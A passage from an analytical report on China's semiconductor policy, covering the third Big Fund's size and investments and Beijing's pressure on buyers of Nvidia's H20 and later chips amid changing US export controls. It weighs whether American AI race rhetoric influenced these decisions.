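| First | September 2014 | 138.7 | | 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204.1 | 47% | 0.21% |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 | 69% | 0.25% |

If the third fund had grown by another 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The actual fund is roughly 15% larger than that. The first two funds averaged a little over 0.21% of GDP. The same share in 2024 would have been about 285 billion yuan, and the third fund is 20% larger. If the third fund had added the same 65 billion yuan that the second added to the first, it would have reached 270 billion yuan, and the actual fund is 28% larger.

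These percentages look more exact than they are. With only two earlier funds, there is just one growth rate to extrapolate from and no way to tell how much such funds normally vary. If the second fund had raised 220 billion yuan instead of 204 billion, a difference too small to suggest a change in policy, the same method would have predicted 349 billion for the third fund, and the actual amount would have fallen slightly below the trend.

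The trend may also be the wrong baseline. The second fund came after the American actions against ZTE and Huawei. If those actions made it larger, the growth rate already includes some reaction to American pressure, and 15% is too low an estimate of the total reaction. China's economy also grew more slowly between 2019 and 2024 than in the five years before, which might have been a reason to expect a smaller increase. On the other hand, a bigger fund can be a sign of success. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim that the size suggested Beijing had become more confident of making real progress in chips. By then SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, which surprised American officials who thought their controls had ruled it out.

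The fund's size therefore gives critics of race talk some support, but not much. By these calculations, Beijing put in between 44 and 75 billion yuan more than it would have by simply continuing the earlier funds. The extra money is payable over years, and an ordinary change of mind about a growing industry could explain it.

### Chip subsidies in other countries

Other governments were also spending heavily on chips. Lim compares the Chinese fund with the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which offered $53 billion in incentives to companies that make chips in the United States. That was about 0.2% of American GDP that year, a little below the third fund's share of Chinese GDP. Japan, Germany, South Korea and India had pledged billions of dollars.

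Governments support their chip industries in different ways, so their spending can't be strictly ranked. South Korea has prepared 17 trillion won (about $12.6 billion) in low-interest loans and a separate fund of 1.1 trillion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. The South Korean government expects private companies to bear most of the 622 trillion won that it wants invested in a chip cluster south of Seoul by 2047. The newspaper complains that the Chinese state shares the risk of an investment, while the Korean state mostly lends money and gives tax credits. Some of the American money is grants, which companies keep, while China's Big Fund buys stakes in companies. Chinese cities and provinces also invest, so China's total is larger than any one fund. The city of Hefei, for example, paid for about 80% of the memory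 chipmaker CXMT's first project.

None of the other countries was under an American chip embargo, yet all of them decided to pay for factories at home. A large Chinese fund in 2024 is therefore less surprising than if only China had one. The fund could still have been partly a response to Washington, since governments watch each other's subsidies and Chinese officials may have wanted to match the CHIPS Act. If so, the two countries were competing over subsidies, and each could say that the other had started it, although China's first Big Fund came eight years before the American law.

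### Corruption cases and ageing funds

Beijing also had domestic reasons to start again with a new fund. In 2022 China's corruption watchdog announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024, two months before the third phase began. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) dates the scandal from July 2022, before the American chip rules of that October.

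There were also losses outside the national fund. Wuhan's city government backed a company called Hongxin, which hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers and meant to rival the world's leading manufacturers. It closed in June 2021 without having sold a chip. Lim attributes the failure to malpractice and fraud, which left the company with a huge funding shortfall.

The scandals explain a change in how the money is managed better than they explain its amount. Beijing had just arrested the managers of one fund and might well have cut the next. Instead it enlarged the next fund, which suggests that it cared a good deal about the fund's aim. The increase doesn't show whether Beijing was responding to American pressure or acting on its older wish for self-reliance.

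The age of the earlier funds explains the timing of the third. A fund of this kind buys for some years and then sells, and by May 2024 the first phase was almost ten years old. Continuing support at close to the earlier rate required a new fund at about that time. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reports that the earlier phases were entering their exit cycle. 조's *중국 국영반도체펀드, SMIC·나우라·AMEC 등 대규모 엑시트*, from the South Korean news agency Newspim, reports that the Big Fund reduced its stakes in 14 listed chip companies within a year, mostly through the first two phases.

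Some of these sales move state money from companies that can now raise their own to companies that can't, so the sales don't mean that the state is leaving the industry. *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) describes a deal in June 2026 that gave the first fund more shares in SMIC. The fund and other investors exchanged their 49% stake in SMIC North, which makes older kinds of chips, for shares in SMIC itself.

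### From plan to registration

Reuters made the plan public on 5 September 2023, in a story carried by The Star as *China to launch new US$40bil state fund to boost chip industry* (2023). Reuters' sources said the authorities had approved the fund in recent months, according to TechNode's *China to boost chip industry with RMB 300 billion fund* (2023). The sources said the target was about 300 billion yuan, including 60 billion from the finance ministry.

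So Chinese officials settled on the fund in roughly the middle of 2023, after the first broad American rule on chips and before the second. This timing is consistent with American talk having influenced the decision by leading to export controls, and it rules out the 2024 talk of AGI as a cause. The vaguer talk of rivalry began early enough to have had an effect, but the date is not specific evidence that it did.

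The date fits the old schedule nearly as well. The second fund followed the first after 61 months, and the third followed the second after 55. Beijing was about half a year early, which does not suggest panic, and Chinese advisers had already proposed a third phase in 2015.

The target of 300 billion yuan was almost exactly in line with the trend from the first two funds, although the planners who drew it up already knew about the October 2022 rule. The additional 44 billion yuan came later. In March 2024 the fund was still collecting money from local governments and state companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Readies $27 Billion Chip Fund to Counter Growing US Curbs* (2024), and by then Washington had tightened its rules again. The tighter rules may have led Beijing to ask for more. But the finance ministry's final contribution was still 60 billion yuan, the sum Reuters had reported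 the year before, so the growth came from the other shareholders. If the central government had decided on a bigger effort in those months, it would probably have increased the ministry's contribution.

Officials' stated reasons reveal little about the planners' motives. The company registration describes the fund's business as managing investments, which could describe any fund. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024), another Reuters story, says that Xi Jinping's drive for self-sufficiency had become more urgent after the American controls, and Caixin wrote of an escalating technology race with the United States. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from journalists and aren't evidence of what the planners thought.

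### What the fund has bought

The first two funds invested across the chip industry but favoured factories. The first put 60 to 70% of its capital into manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). The second focused more on suppliers than the first had, as American restrictions grew.

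The third fund gave equipment a much larger place than the first fund had. In December 2024 it set up a smaller fund, Guotou Jixin, to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials, and provided 99.9% of its 71 billion yuan. That is about a fifth of the third fund's capital, whereas the first fund spent roughly 2% on the same things. Both figures for the third fund are capital, not spending, but the 71 billion shows what the managers intend. Washington placed more chipmaking tools under export controls the same month, but the fund's emphasis on tools predated that rule. China Economic Review's *China launching $40bn chip industry fund* cites a Reuters report that chipmaking equipment would be one main area of investment.

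In June 2025 Bloomberg reported a further change. As Tom's Hardware explains, the managers had meant to support makers of chipmaking tools in general, but now wanted to concentrate on lithography and chip design software. Chinese lithography was decades behind, though Chinese etching and deposition machines were already good. Cadence and Synopsys, the leading American suppliers of design software, had recently been required to get export licences to sell advanced products to China. Bloomberg named Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a lithography company, and Empyrean, a design software company, as possible recipients.

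The fund's first disclosed investment came in September 2025, when Guotou Jixin committed up to 450 million yuan to Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the deposition toolmaker Piotech. Piotech Jianke makes machines for stacking chips on top of each other, a way to get more performance without printing finer circuits. In the first half of 2025 it had sales of only 1.1 million yuan and lost 37 million yuan. The first Big Fund had already picked out Piotech in 2014, though TrendForce presents the new deal as a major strategic shift. The technology does offer a way around the lack of advanced lithography.

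By August 2026 the fund had invested in three fields: packaging (assembling finished chips into working parts) and ready-made circuit designs; equipment and materials; and AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) lists these fields, citing the Chinese chip news site ijiwei. Some other deals appear in company announcements and registry entries.

| Date | Company | Business | Stake or sum |
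|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Piotech Jianke | Machines for stacking chips | Up to 450 million yuan |
| December 2025 | SMIC South | Chips of 14 nanometres and below | 8.36%, about 13 billion yuan |
| By August 2026 | Tiansui Xinyuan | Circuit designs for image and display chips | 31.58% for 300 million yuan |
| By August 2026 | Anhui Juhe Microelectronics | Advanced packaging | 18% |
| By August 2026 | YunSilicon, TsingMicro, Beijing Aijieko Xin | Networking chips and AI chips | |
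| July 2026 | Shenyang Zhengxin | Part-owner of a maker of gas-delivery parts for chip tools | |
| October 2026 | A new Hua Hong factory in Wuxi | Specialty chips | 15%, about 4 billion yuan |

The third fund's stake in SMIC South cost an estimated $1.8 billion, or 13 billion yuan. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) reports that investors agreed to pay $7.778 billion for $3.577 billion of new registered capital, or about $2.17 per dollar. The third fund came in as a new shareholder with 8.36% of an enlarged capital of $10.08 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025). That stake is $843 million of registered capital, and the estimate assumes the fund paid the investors' average price for it.

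This investment is nearly thirty times the one in Piotech Jianke, and it went to a chip factory. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies SMIC South as the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7-nanometre process. The third fund is commonly described as turning from factories to tools, which is true of the number of deals and perhaps of its plans, but not of the money whose destination is known.

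The Hua Hong deal fits that description even less. 东方财富网's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股华虹宏力旗下公司* (2026), citing the company registry, reports that a smaller fund under the third phase took 15% of the new factory company. At face value the stake is worth about $625 million, roughly nine times the Piotech Jianke commitment. 世界新聞網's *投資21.2億美元 華虹宏力擴產12吋晶圓* describes the factory as a specialty line for about 55,000 wafers a month. Hua Hong's recent specialty processes, for products such as car chips, are at 40 and 55 nanometres, several generations behind the chips that American controls target.

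Nearly two and a half years after the fund began, its investments with a known or calculable price total about 18 billion yuan, or 5% of its capital. The actual figure is higher because several deals have no published price.

### Controls and targets

Most of these purchases are in areas that the controls have made difficult. Chinese factories can't freely buy the best foreign tools, SMIC can't easily expand its advanced lines, and Chinese AI companies can't count on American chips. The effort has become detailed enough to include gas-delivery parts. Shenyang Zhengxin's subsidiary bought control of Compart, a Singapore-based company that supplies more than 70% of the world's flow blocks of one type, which channel gas inside chipmaking machines. 凤凰网's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) quotes the firm behind the purchase, a Chinese maker of precision parts for chip tools, as saying that foreign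 companies had long monopolized the core technology.

The export controls therefore explain the fund's choice of targets better than they explain its size. A total 15% above a doubtful trend could have many causes, but a tenfold increase in the share set aside for equipment and materials needs a more specific explanation, which the controls provide.

The problem with this inference is that Washington chose to restrict goods that China could not make, and a Chinese fund that wanted self-reliance for its own reasons would invest in the same goods. China's 2015 roadmap had already set targets for domestic chipmaking tools, and China was missing them by a wide margin. Factories and memory chipmakers had grown large enough to raise money from ordinary investors, so the state had less need to fund them. Investors cited by China Policy expect the third fund to be cautious after the corruption cases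 and to avoid mature, competitive parts of the industry.

The reported change of June 2025 could distinguish between the two explanations, because an older plan would not explain why design software became a priority soon after Washington restricted it. But the reporting relies on unnamed sources, and none of the deals in the table is with a lithography company or a maker of design software. If such investments follow, they will be better evidence that American race talk affected Chinese policy through export controls than the fund's investments so far.

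In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again but did not offer to allow sales of the most advanced chipmaking tools. The fund is concerned with tools and factories, so it had little reason to change course, and the easing is a weak test of whether American policy influences it. The fund made its first disclosed investment two months later.

The fund gives almost no support to the strong version of the warning, that American talk has drawn China into a race to AGI. AI chips are one of its three fields, but it also invests in car chips and gas fittings, and it is known to have put far more money into factories than into AI chip designers. The government also gave its banks ten years to pay into the fund, which would be unlikely if it expected AGI within a few years and believed that whoever got there first would dominate the rest. Beijing did not design this fund to prepare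 for AGI, though it could still be preparing through other bodies.

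## Chinese pressure against Nvidia's H20 chip, 2024 to 2025

The third chip fund can help Chinese companies make chips but can't make anyone buy them, and Chinese officials have pressed buyers separately. In September 2024 they were advising technology companies to prefer Chinese AI chips, and by November 2025 they had reportedly ordered some data centres to remove foreign ones. The pressure rose most in the summer of 2025, just after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, so a new American restriction can't explain the timing. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders had taken offence at a remark on American television. This makes the H20 the best available case of American words changing Chinese policy.

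### How outsiders learn of window guidance

Officials applied most of this pressure through window guidance, which means informal instructions to companies, usually spoken and unpublished. The term comes from central banking, where the Bank of Japan used to tell commercial banks privately how much to lend. A Chinese regulator may simply call a company in and ask why it is buying a particular chip, leaving the company to infer what the regulator wants. Companies seldom ignore such hints. The main regulator involved was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet. The CAC can "ruin a company's day with a single phone call", according to Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), which retells the Financial Times report.

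Informal instructions also suit the government, which can tighten, relax or deny them without changing any law. One person close to the discussions told the Financial Times that this informality left "some room for future changes".

Outsiders learn of window guidance when people at the companies, their suppliers or the ministries talk to journalists, nearly always anonymously. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, uses the word "reportedly" in its entries on China's steps against foreign AI chips. The type of evidence varies from step to step.

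| Date | Chinese step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Guidance to buy Chinese AI chips instead of the H20 | Unnamed people |
| By March 2025 | Energy rules for data centres that the H20 fails | Documents that journalists have read |
| 20 July 2025 | Warning about back doors in foreign chips | Public statement |
| 31 July 2025 | Summons of Nvidia over the H20 | Public statement |
| July and August 2025 | Pressure to justify, reduce or suspend H20 orders | Unnamed people, whose accounts differ |
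| September 2025 | Order to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed people, in two separate reports |
| September and October 2025 | Customs checks on chip imports | Three unnamed people |
| October and November 2025 | Ban on foreign AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Two unnamed people |

Both public statements are about security. Almost everything else outsiders know about the companies' orders and the officials' motives comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

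### Guidance to prefer Chinese chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American limits on its better chips took effect in late 2023. Those limits mainly concern how many calculations a chip can do per second. Nvidia cut that figure to about 14% of the high-end H100's, according to an analyst's estimate in Mobile World Live. It kept the fast memory, so the H20 was still good at inference (running a trained model). The H20 became the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion, 13% of its total.

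Bloomberg reported in late September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, both to help Chinese chipmakers and to prepare technology companies for further American restrictions (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024, *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips*). Officials were still willing to tolerate purchases of foreign chips. Millennium Post's *China urges local cos to stay away from Nvidia's chips* (2024), drawing on the same report, adds that Beijing avoided a ban because it didn't want to handicap its own AI startups or raise tensions with Washington.

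By March 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was advising companies to use chips that met strict energy standards in new and expanded data centres. The H20 did not meet them. Harici, a Turkish news site that carried the Financial Times report, cites two people who said the regulator had quietly discouraged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying the chip for several months. Saving electricity is a doubtful explanation for this pressure. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reported that November that the Chinese chips used more power than the Nvidia chips they replaced, and that local governments were subsidizing the electricity to make up for it.

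None of this had much effect at first. Quartz reported that officials were not strictly enforcing the energy rules and that Chinese companies had increased their H20 orders after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January. Officials clearly preferred Chinese chips by then, but they still let companies buy Nvidia's.

### The American ban, its reversal and Lutnick's remark

Officials had told companies to prepare for further restrictions, and these came within seven months. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would indefinitely need a licence to ship the H20 to China, because the American government feared the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. According to Fudzilla, Chinese companies tried chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, during the ban, and some came to think they could manage with them for inference.

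On 14 July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal on CNBC the next day. In the interview, which Quartz quotes, he said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, and that the United States wanted to stay one step ahead so that the Chinese would keep buying American ones. He wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. He also said that Washington was withholding its three best products and had settled on selling the "fourth best".

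In the same interview, Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal. According to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025), American negotiators had told China they would resume the sales as part of an agreement over rare-earth magnets, which American industry needed. Beijing had therefore received the H20 as a concession, but within weeks its regulators were pressing companies not to buy it.

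### The back-door allegation

According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures Nvidia Over Serious Security Issues in H20 Chip, Demands Explanation*, China's Ministry of State Security warned on 20 July that some foreign-made chips had back doors, which are hidden ways to control a device or take data from it without the owner's knowledge. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged back-door risk in the H20. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, says the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates the regulator's statement, notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

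The allegation had an American source. In May, Congressman Bill Foster had proposed a bill that would require Nvidia to build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) cites the bill as background to the summons, and Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported in August that the Trump administration was considering the idea too. That month Reuters ran a headline stating that Washington had embedded trackers in some AI chip shipments. The headline appears in a reading list attached to Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*.

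So Chinese officials had good reason to worry about tracking. But neither a tracker in a shipment nor a bill about future chips was evidence of a back door in the H20, which Chinese companies had been buying since 2024. The officials' questions also went beyond security. Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters story from August 2025, reports that they asked companies why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers. Another security concern was that the papers Nvidia wanted its customers to submit for American government review might contain client data.

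The security concern was probably sincere, but it was also convenient. In 2016 Xi had said that China should keep importing foreign technology that was secure. If the H20 was insecure, officials could press companies to refuse it without openly departing from that policy. To the extent that the tracking proposals alarmed Beijing, they are evidence for an effect on Chinese policy through export controls, because American lawmakers wanted tracking to enforce those controls.

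### Guidance to suspend H20 orders

Four news organisations described the pressure on buyers around 12 August. They agreed that officials had been questioning companies about the H20, but their accounts differed on what the officials had demanded.

The Information published the strongest account, citing three people briefed on the matter who said that in the previous two weeks the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. Reuters' three sources said that nobody had ordered the companies to stop. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg, 2025) described notices that discouraged use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu and Olcott, Financial Times, 2025) reported that the industry ministry and other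 regulators wanted companies to explain why Chinese alternatives would not meet their needs.

These accounts may all be accurate. Several agencies were involved, and they may have told different companies different things. According to Fudzilla, the CAC told the big platforms to freeze their H20 purchases, the industry ministry repeated the warning privately, and the NDRC urged companies to avoid all Nvidia products. One company could also take a regulator's request to justify a purchase as an order, while another does not.

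Three weeks later, Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted the H20, partly because Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough chips. This comes from BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), another Reuters story, which cites four people with knowledge of procurement discussions. Reuters again found that officials had not ordered the companies to stop buying it. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock in July, worth between $6 billion and $8.4 billion at the price Reuters gives. But it had not shipped any under the new licences, because it was still settling how to pay the American government the 15% of sales revenue that Trump had demanded. Chinese pressure alone therefore can't explain the lack of deliveries that summer.

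Four newsrooms with their own sources reported the pressure, which is good evidence that it existed, but their reports are weaker evidence of its exact terms. On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). But in October the Financial Times wrote that the September instruction had covered all Nvidia products. The newspaper may have learned more by then or repeated the mistake.

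Motives are even harder to establish. An employee can know what a regulator told the company without knowing why China's leaders wanted it. Sources may also want to send a message. A Chinese official who blames an American cabinet secretary's rudeness is telling Washington that more polite language or better chips might reopen the market.

### From the RTX Pro 6000D to state data centres

In July, Nvidia had introduced a second chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which was built for workstations but which customers could also use for AI. Several companies had said they would order tens of thousands and had begun testing it when the CAC told them to stop in mid-September. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025) cites three people with knowledge of the order, and *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (Bloomberg, 2025) confirmed it from its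 own sources. The order was firmer than the guidance on the H20, and the companies obeyed it quickly.

The reported reason had also changed. Regulators had called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all design AI chips, and asked how their products compared with the ones Nvidia could sell in China. According to one of the newspaper's sources, the regulators concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. An industry insider said that leaders now expected domestic supply to meet demand. In the same week, state media reported that the telecoms company China Unicom would use Alibaba's chips in one of its data centres (Fortune, 2025).

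Customs officers then began to enforce the guidance. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reported in October 2025 that teams at major ports were checking chip shipments, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duty. One person said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones, which American officials had been trying to keep out of China for three years. By the newspaper's count, at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips had entered China illegally in the three months from May.

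In early November Reuters reported, citing two sources, that a rule allowed new data centre projects with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case about the rest. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which carried the story, adds that the state had put more than $100 billion into AI data centres since 2021 and that most Chinese data centres had received some public money. A nationwide rule would therefore cover a large part of the market, but the sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and they did not say who had issued it. One private company in the north-west had already suspended a project planned with Nvidia chips.

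Later that month, two ByteDance employees told The Information that regulators had barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

Even if some of these reports are wrong in detail, Chinese policy hardened. In September 2024 officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips but let them choose. A year later they were cancelling orders and inspecting cargo, while Washington was willing to sell.

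### What Lutnick's remark changed

The claim that Lutnick's words caused part of this comes from a Financial Times report of 21 August 2025. サクッと読める英文ビジネスニュース, a Japanese blog on English-language business news, quotes it at length in *AIチップ輸出に立ちはだかる新たな壁* (2025). Two people "with knowledge of the latest regulatory decision-making" said that some senior leaders had found the remarks "insulting", and that policymakers had then looked for ways to restrict purchases. A person close to the policymakers, who may have been one of those two, said the speech gave a coalition of regulators "one more reason" to push harder for Chinese chips. Others with knowledge of the companies' plans said the companies had postponed or greatly reduced their H20 orders.

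The word "addicted" probably made things worse. According to the blog, it recalled the Opium Wars, which Britain fought in the nineteenth century to keep China open to British trade, including opium.

The first statement about motive, that Lutnick's insult led policymakers to look for restrictions, implies that the insult may have set off the whole campaign. The second, that it gave them one more reason for a campaign already under way, fits the rest of the evidence better, because regulators had been discouraging H20 purchases for at least ten months before Lutnick spoke.

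The timing doesn't establish whether Lutnick's remark prompted Beijing to discourage purchases of the H20. He gave the interview one day after Nvidia announced that sales would resume. During the ban, Beijing had little reason to discourage companies from ordering a chip that Washington wouldn't let Nvidia ship. If officials had meant all along to keep discouraging the H20, they would have started again in the second half of July whatever Lutnick said. Accounts also differ on how quickly they acted. Notebookcheck, summarizing the Financial Times, says the CAC issued its guidance within a week of the remark, but The Information's figure of two weeks would put it at the end of July or later. By then the state security ministry had issued its warning and the White House had published its AI Action Plan.

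The sources' testimony is therefore the only evidence connecting the remark with the policy. It is specific and comes from people who seem to have been well placed, but no other news organisation seems to have found the same thing independently. Reuters' account of the August meetings mentions information risks and domestic suppliers but not an insult. This omission is weak evidence against the story, since a regulator would be unlikely to tell a company that China's leaders felt insulted.

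Confidence in Chinese chips explains the September order better than the remark does. The order came two months after the interview and, according to the same newspaper, just after regulators had compared Chinese chips with Nvidia's. Confidence explains the pressure in July and August less well, because Chinese chips were in short supply. The Financial Times' sources said in August that a ban on foreign chips for inference was unlikely soon because China could not make enough of its own, though several new production lines were due to open in 2026. In September, engineers at Chinese companies still told Reuters that Nvidia's chips performed better, but officials may have become confident before the companies did.

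Some of the pressure could also have been a bargaining tactic. Chen's *For Nvidia* notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and Semafor's *China bans Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) suggested that the September order might be a way to push Washington into approving exports. Trump had said in August that he might allow a reduced version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest type of chip, so Beijing could hope to get a better chip by refusing the H20. Analysts offered a similar explanation when Beijing resisted the more powerful H200 in January 2026.

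But the ministries' behaviour does not fit a simple bargaining tactic. Fudzilla reports that the commerce and foreign ministries, which deal with other governments, were friendly to Nvidia, while the agencies that regulate technology and promote Chinese industry applied the pressure. The pressure also continued after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce at the end of October. The data-centre orders went out over several weeks, so some may have come before the truce, but the restriction on ByteDance was reported almost a month after it.

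The April ban may have mattered more than anything Lutnick said. Chinese officials had warned companies in 2024 that American supply was unreliable, and Washington then cut it off for three months and restored it in exchange for magnets. A company that had built its plans around the H20 had little reason to assume that the next American decision would favor it. In September an executive at a Chinese technology company told the Financial Times that people had earlier hoped Nvidia supply would resume if relations improved, but that it was now "all hands on deck" to build a domestic system.

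Most likely, Beijing would have discouraged H20 purchases in the summer of 2025 even without the remark, and the remark made regulators act somewhat sooner or press somewhat harder. It is much less likely to have caused the customs checks or the data-centre rule. Both came months later, and nobody has reported the remark as a reason for either.

### Dependence and race framing

Even this modest effect concerns an insult about dependence rather than talk of a race. In the passages that gave offence, Lutnick said that China should stay a customer for inferior goods. He did not say that one country had to win a contest in AI, or mention AGI or lasting dominance. A Chinese leader with no interest in AGI could find his remark about inferior goods offensive, and Xi had called foreign control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger nine years earlier.

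The US government also spoke explicitly of a race that month. The AI Action Plan, which came out eight days after the interview, opens with a line about a race for global dominance. None of the accounts of the H20 decision cites a source saying that this language influenced Chinese officials. Trivium China mentions the plan in connection with the summons, but the summons was about chip tracking, which the plan also proposed to explore.

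Critics of race talk could answer that wanting to keep China dependent is itself a form of race framing. David Sacks, the White House adviser who thought America would win the race if the world ran on American technology, was also on CNBC that day. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). A month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick about how to balance "the desire to keep China dependent on U.S. hardware" with limits on Chinese AI. It suggested selling China only chips slightly better than the best China could make in quantity.

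So Lutnick had bluntly stated a view that others in Washington shared. On this argument, race framing led Washington to let China buy second-rate chips, and Chinese leaders reacted to the purpose of the sales. Race framing would then have affected Chinese policy indirectly, through the easing of export controls rather than the controls themselves. This is plausible, but an ordinary wish to sell chips would also be enough to explain the sales. Nvidia had been lobbying to keep its Chinese customers, and any supplier wants its customers to find it hard to leave.

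It also limits what more tactful language could have achieved. If Chinese leaders objected to the dependence itself, they would have objected however politely the commerce secretary had spoken. If they objected only to the insult, politeness would have helped, but the episode would be little evidence of the effects of calling AI a race.

This case is evidence against the strong version of the warning. According to the Financial Times, Chinese technology companies argued that doing without Nvidia's chips would slow their AI work and hurt China's chance of winning a technology arms race with the United States. Regulators pressed them to do without the chips anyway. Reuters warned that the data-centre rule could widen the American lead in AI computing power. A government racing to AGI might still have made this choice if it was very confident in China's own chips. More likely, Beijing accepted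 slower AI progress for a while to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

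## What China did when Washington eased and then tightened, 2025 to 2026

China did not lose much by turning down the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, because Chinese chips could already do some of its work. In December 2025 President Trump offered Nvidia's much better H200, which no Chinese chip could match. If Beijing had hardened its policy simply because of American pressure, a concession of this size should have softened it. In November 2026 Washington tightened again by restricting the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two reversals make a rough experiment, although American officials kept talking about winning at AI throughout.

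### The terms of the H200 offer

Trump announced the sales on 8 December 2025, after trade negotiations and a meeting with Xi Jinping. Nvidia could sell the H200 and its competitor AMD the similar MI325X, and the American government would take a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but Nvidia had not reduced its performance for the Chinese market. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November 2026, describes the H200 as useful for training AI models and still ahead of the Chinese alternatives.

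The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for chips of this class. Now it would decide each application separately, subject to strict conditions. A company could ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. It had to certify that American buyers would not wait longer as a result, and its Chinese customers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

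An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before export. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States first, which let the US government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

The easing was real but limited. The bureau still presumed it would refuse licences for chips going to Chinese companies' sites in other countries, and it could slow or stop sales to China without changing the rule, because it decided each licence individually. In practice it seems to have been keen to approve sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to work faster.

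### How many chips reached China

Beijing blocked the first H200 shipments. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that by 13 January David Sacks of the White House was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. Two weeks later Chinese officials appeared to change their minds. *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (Geo.tv, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, while other companies waited. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, far more than Nvidia had in stock.

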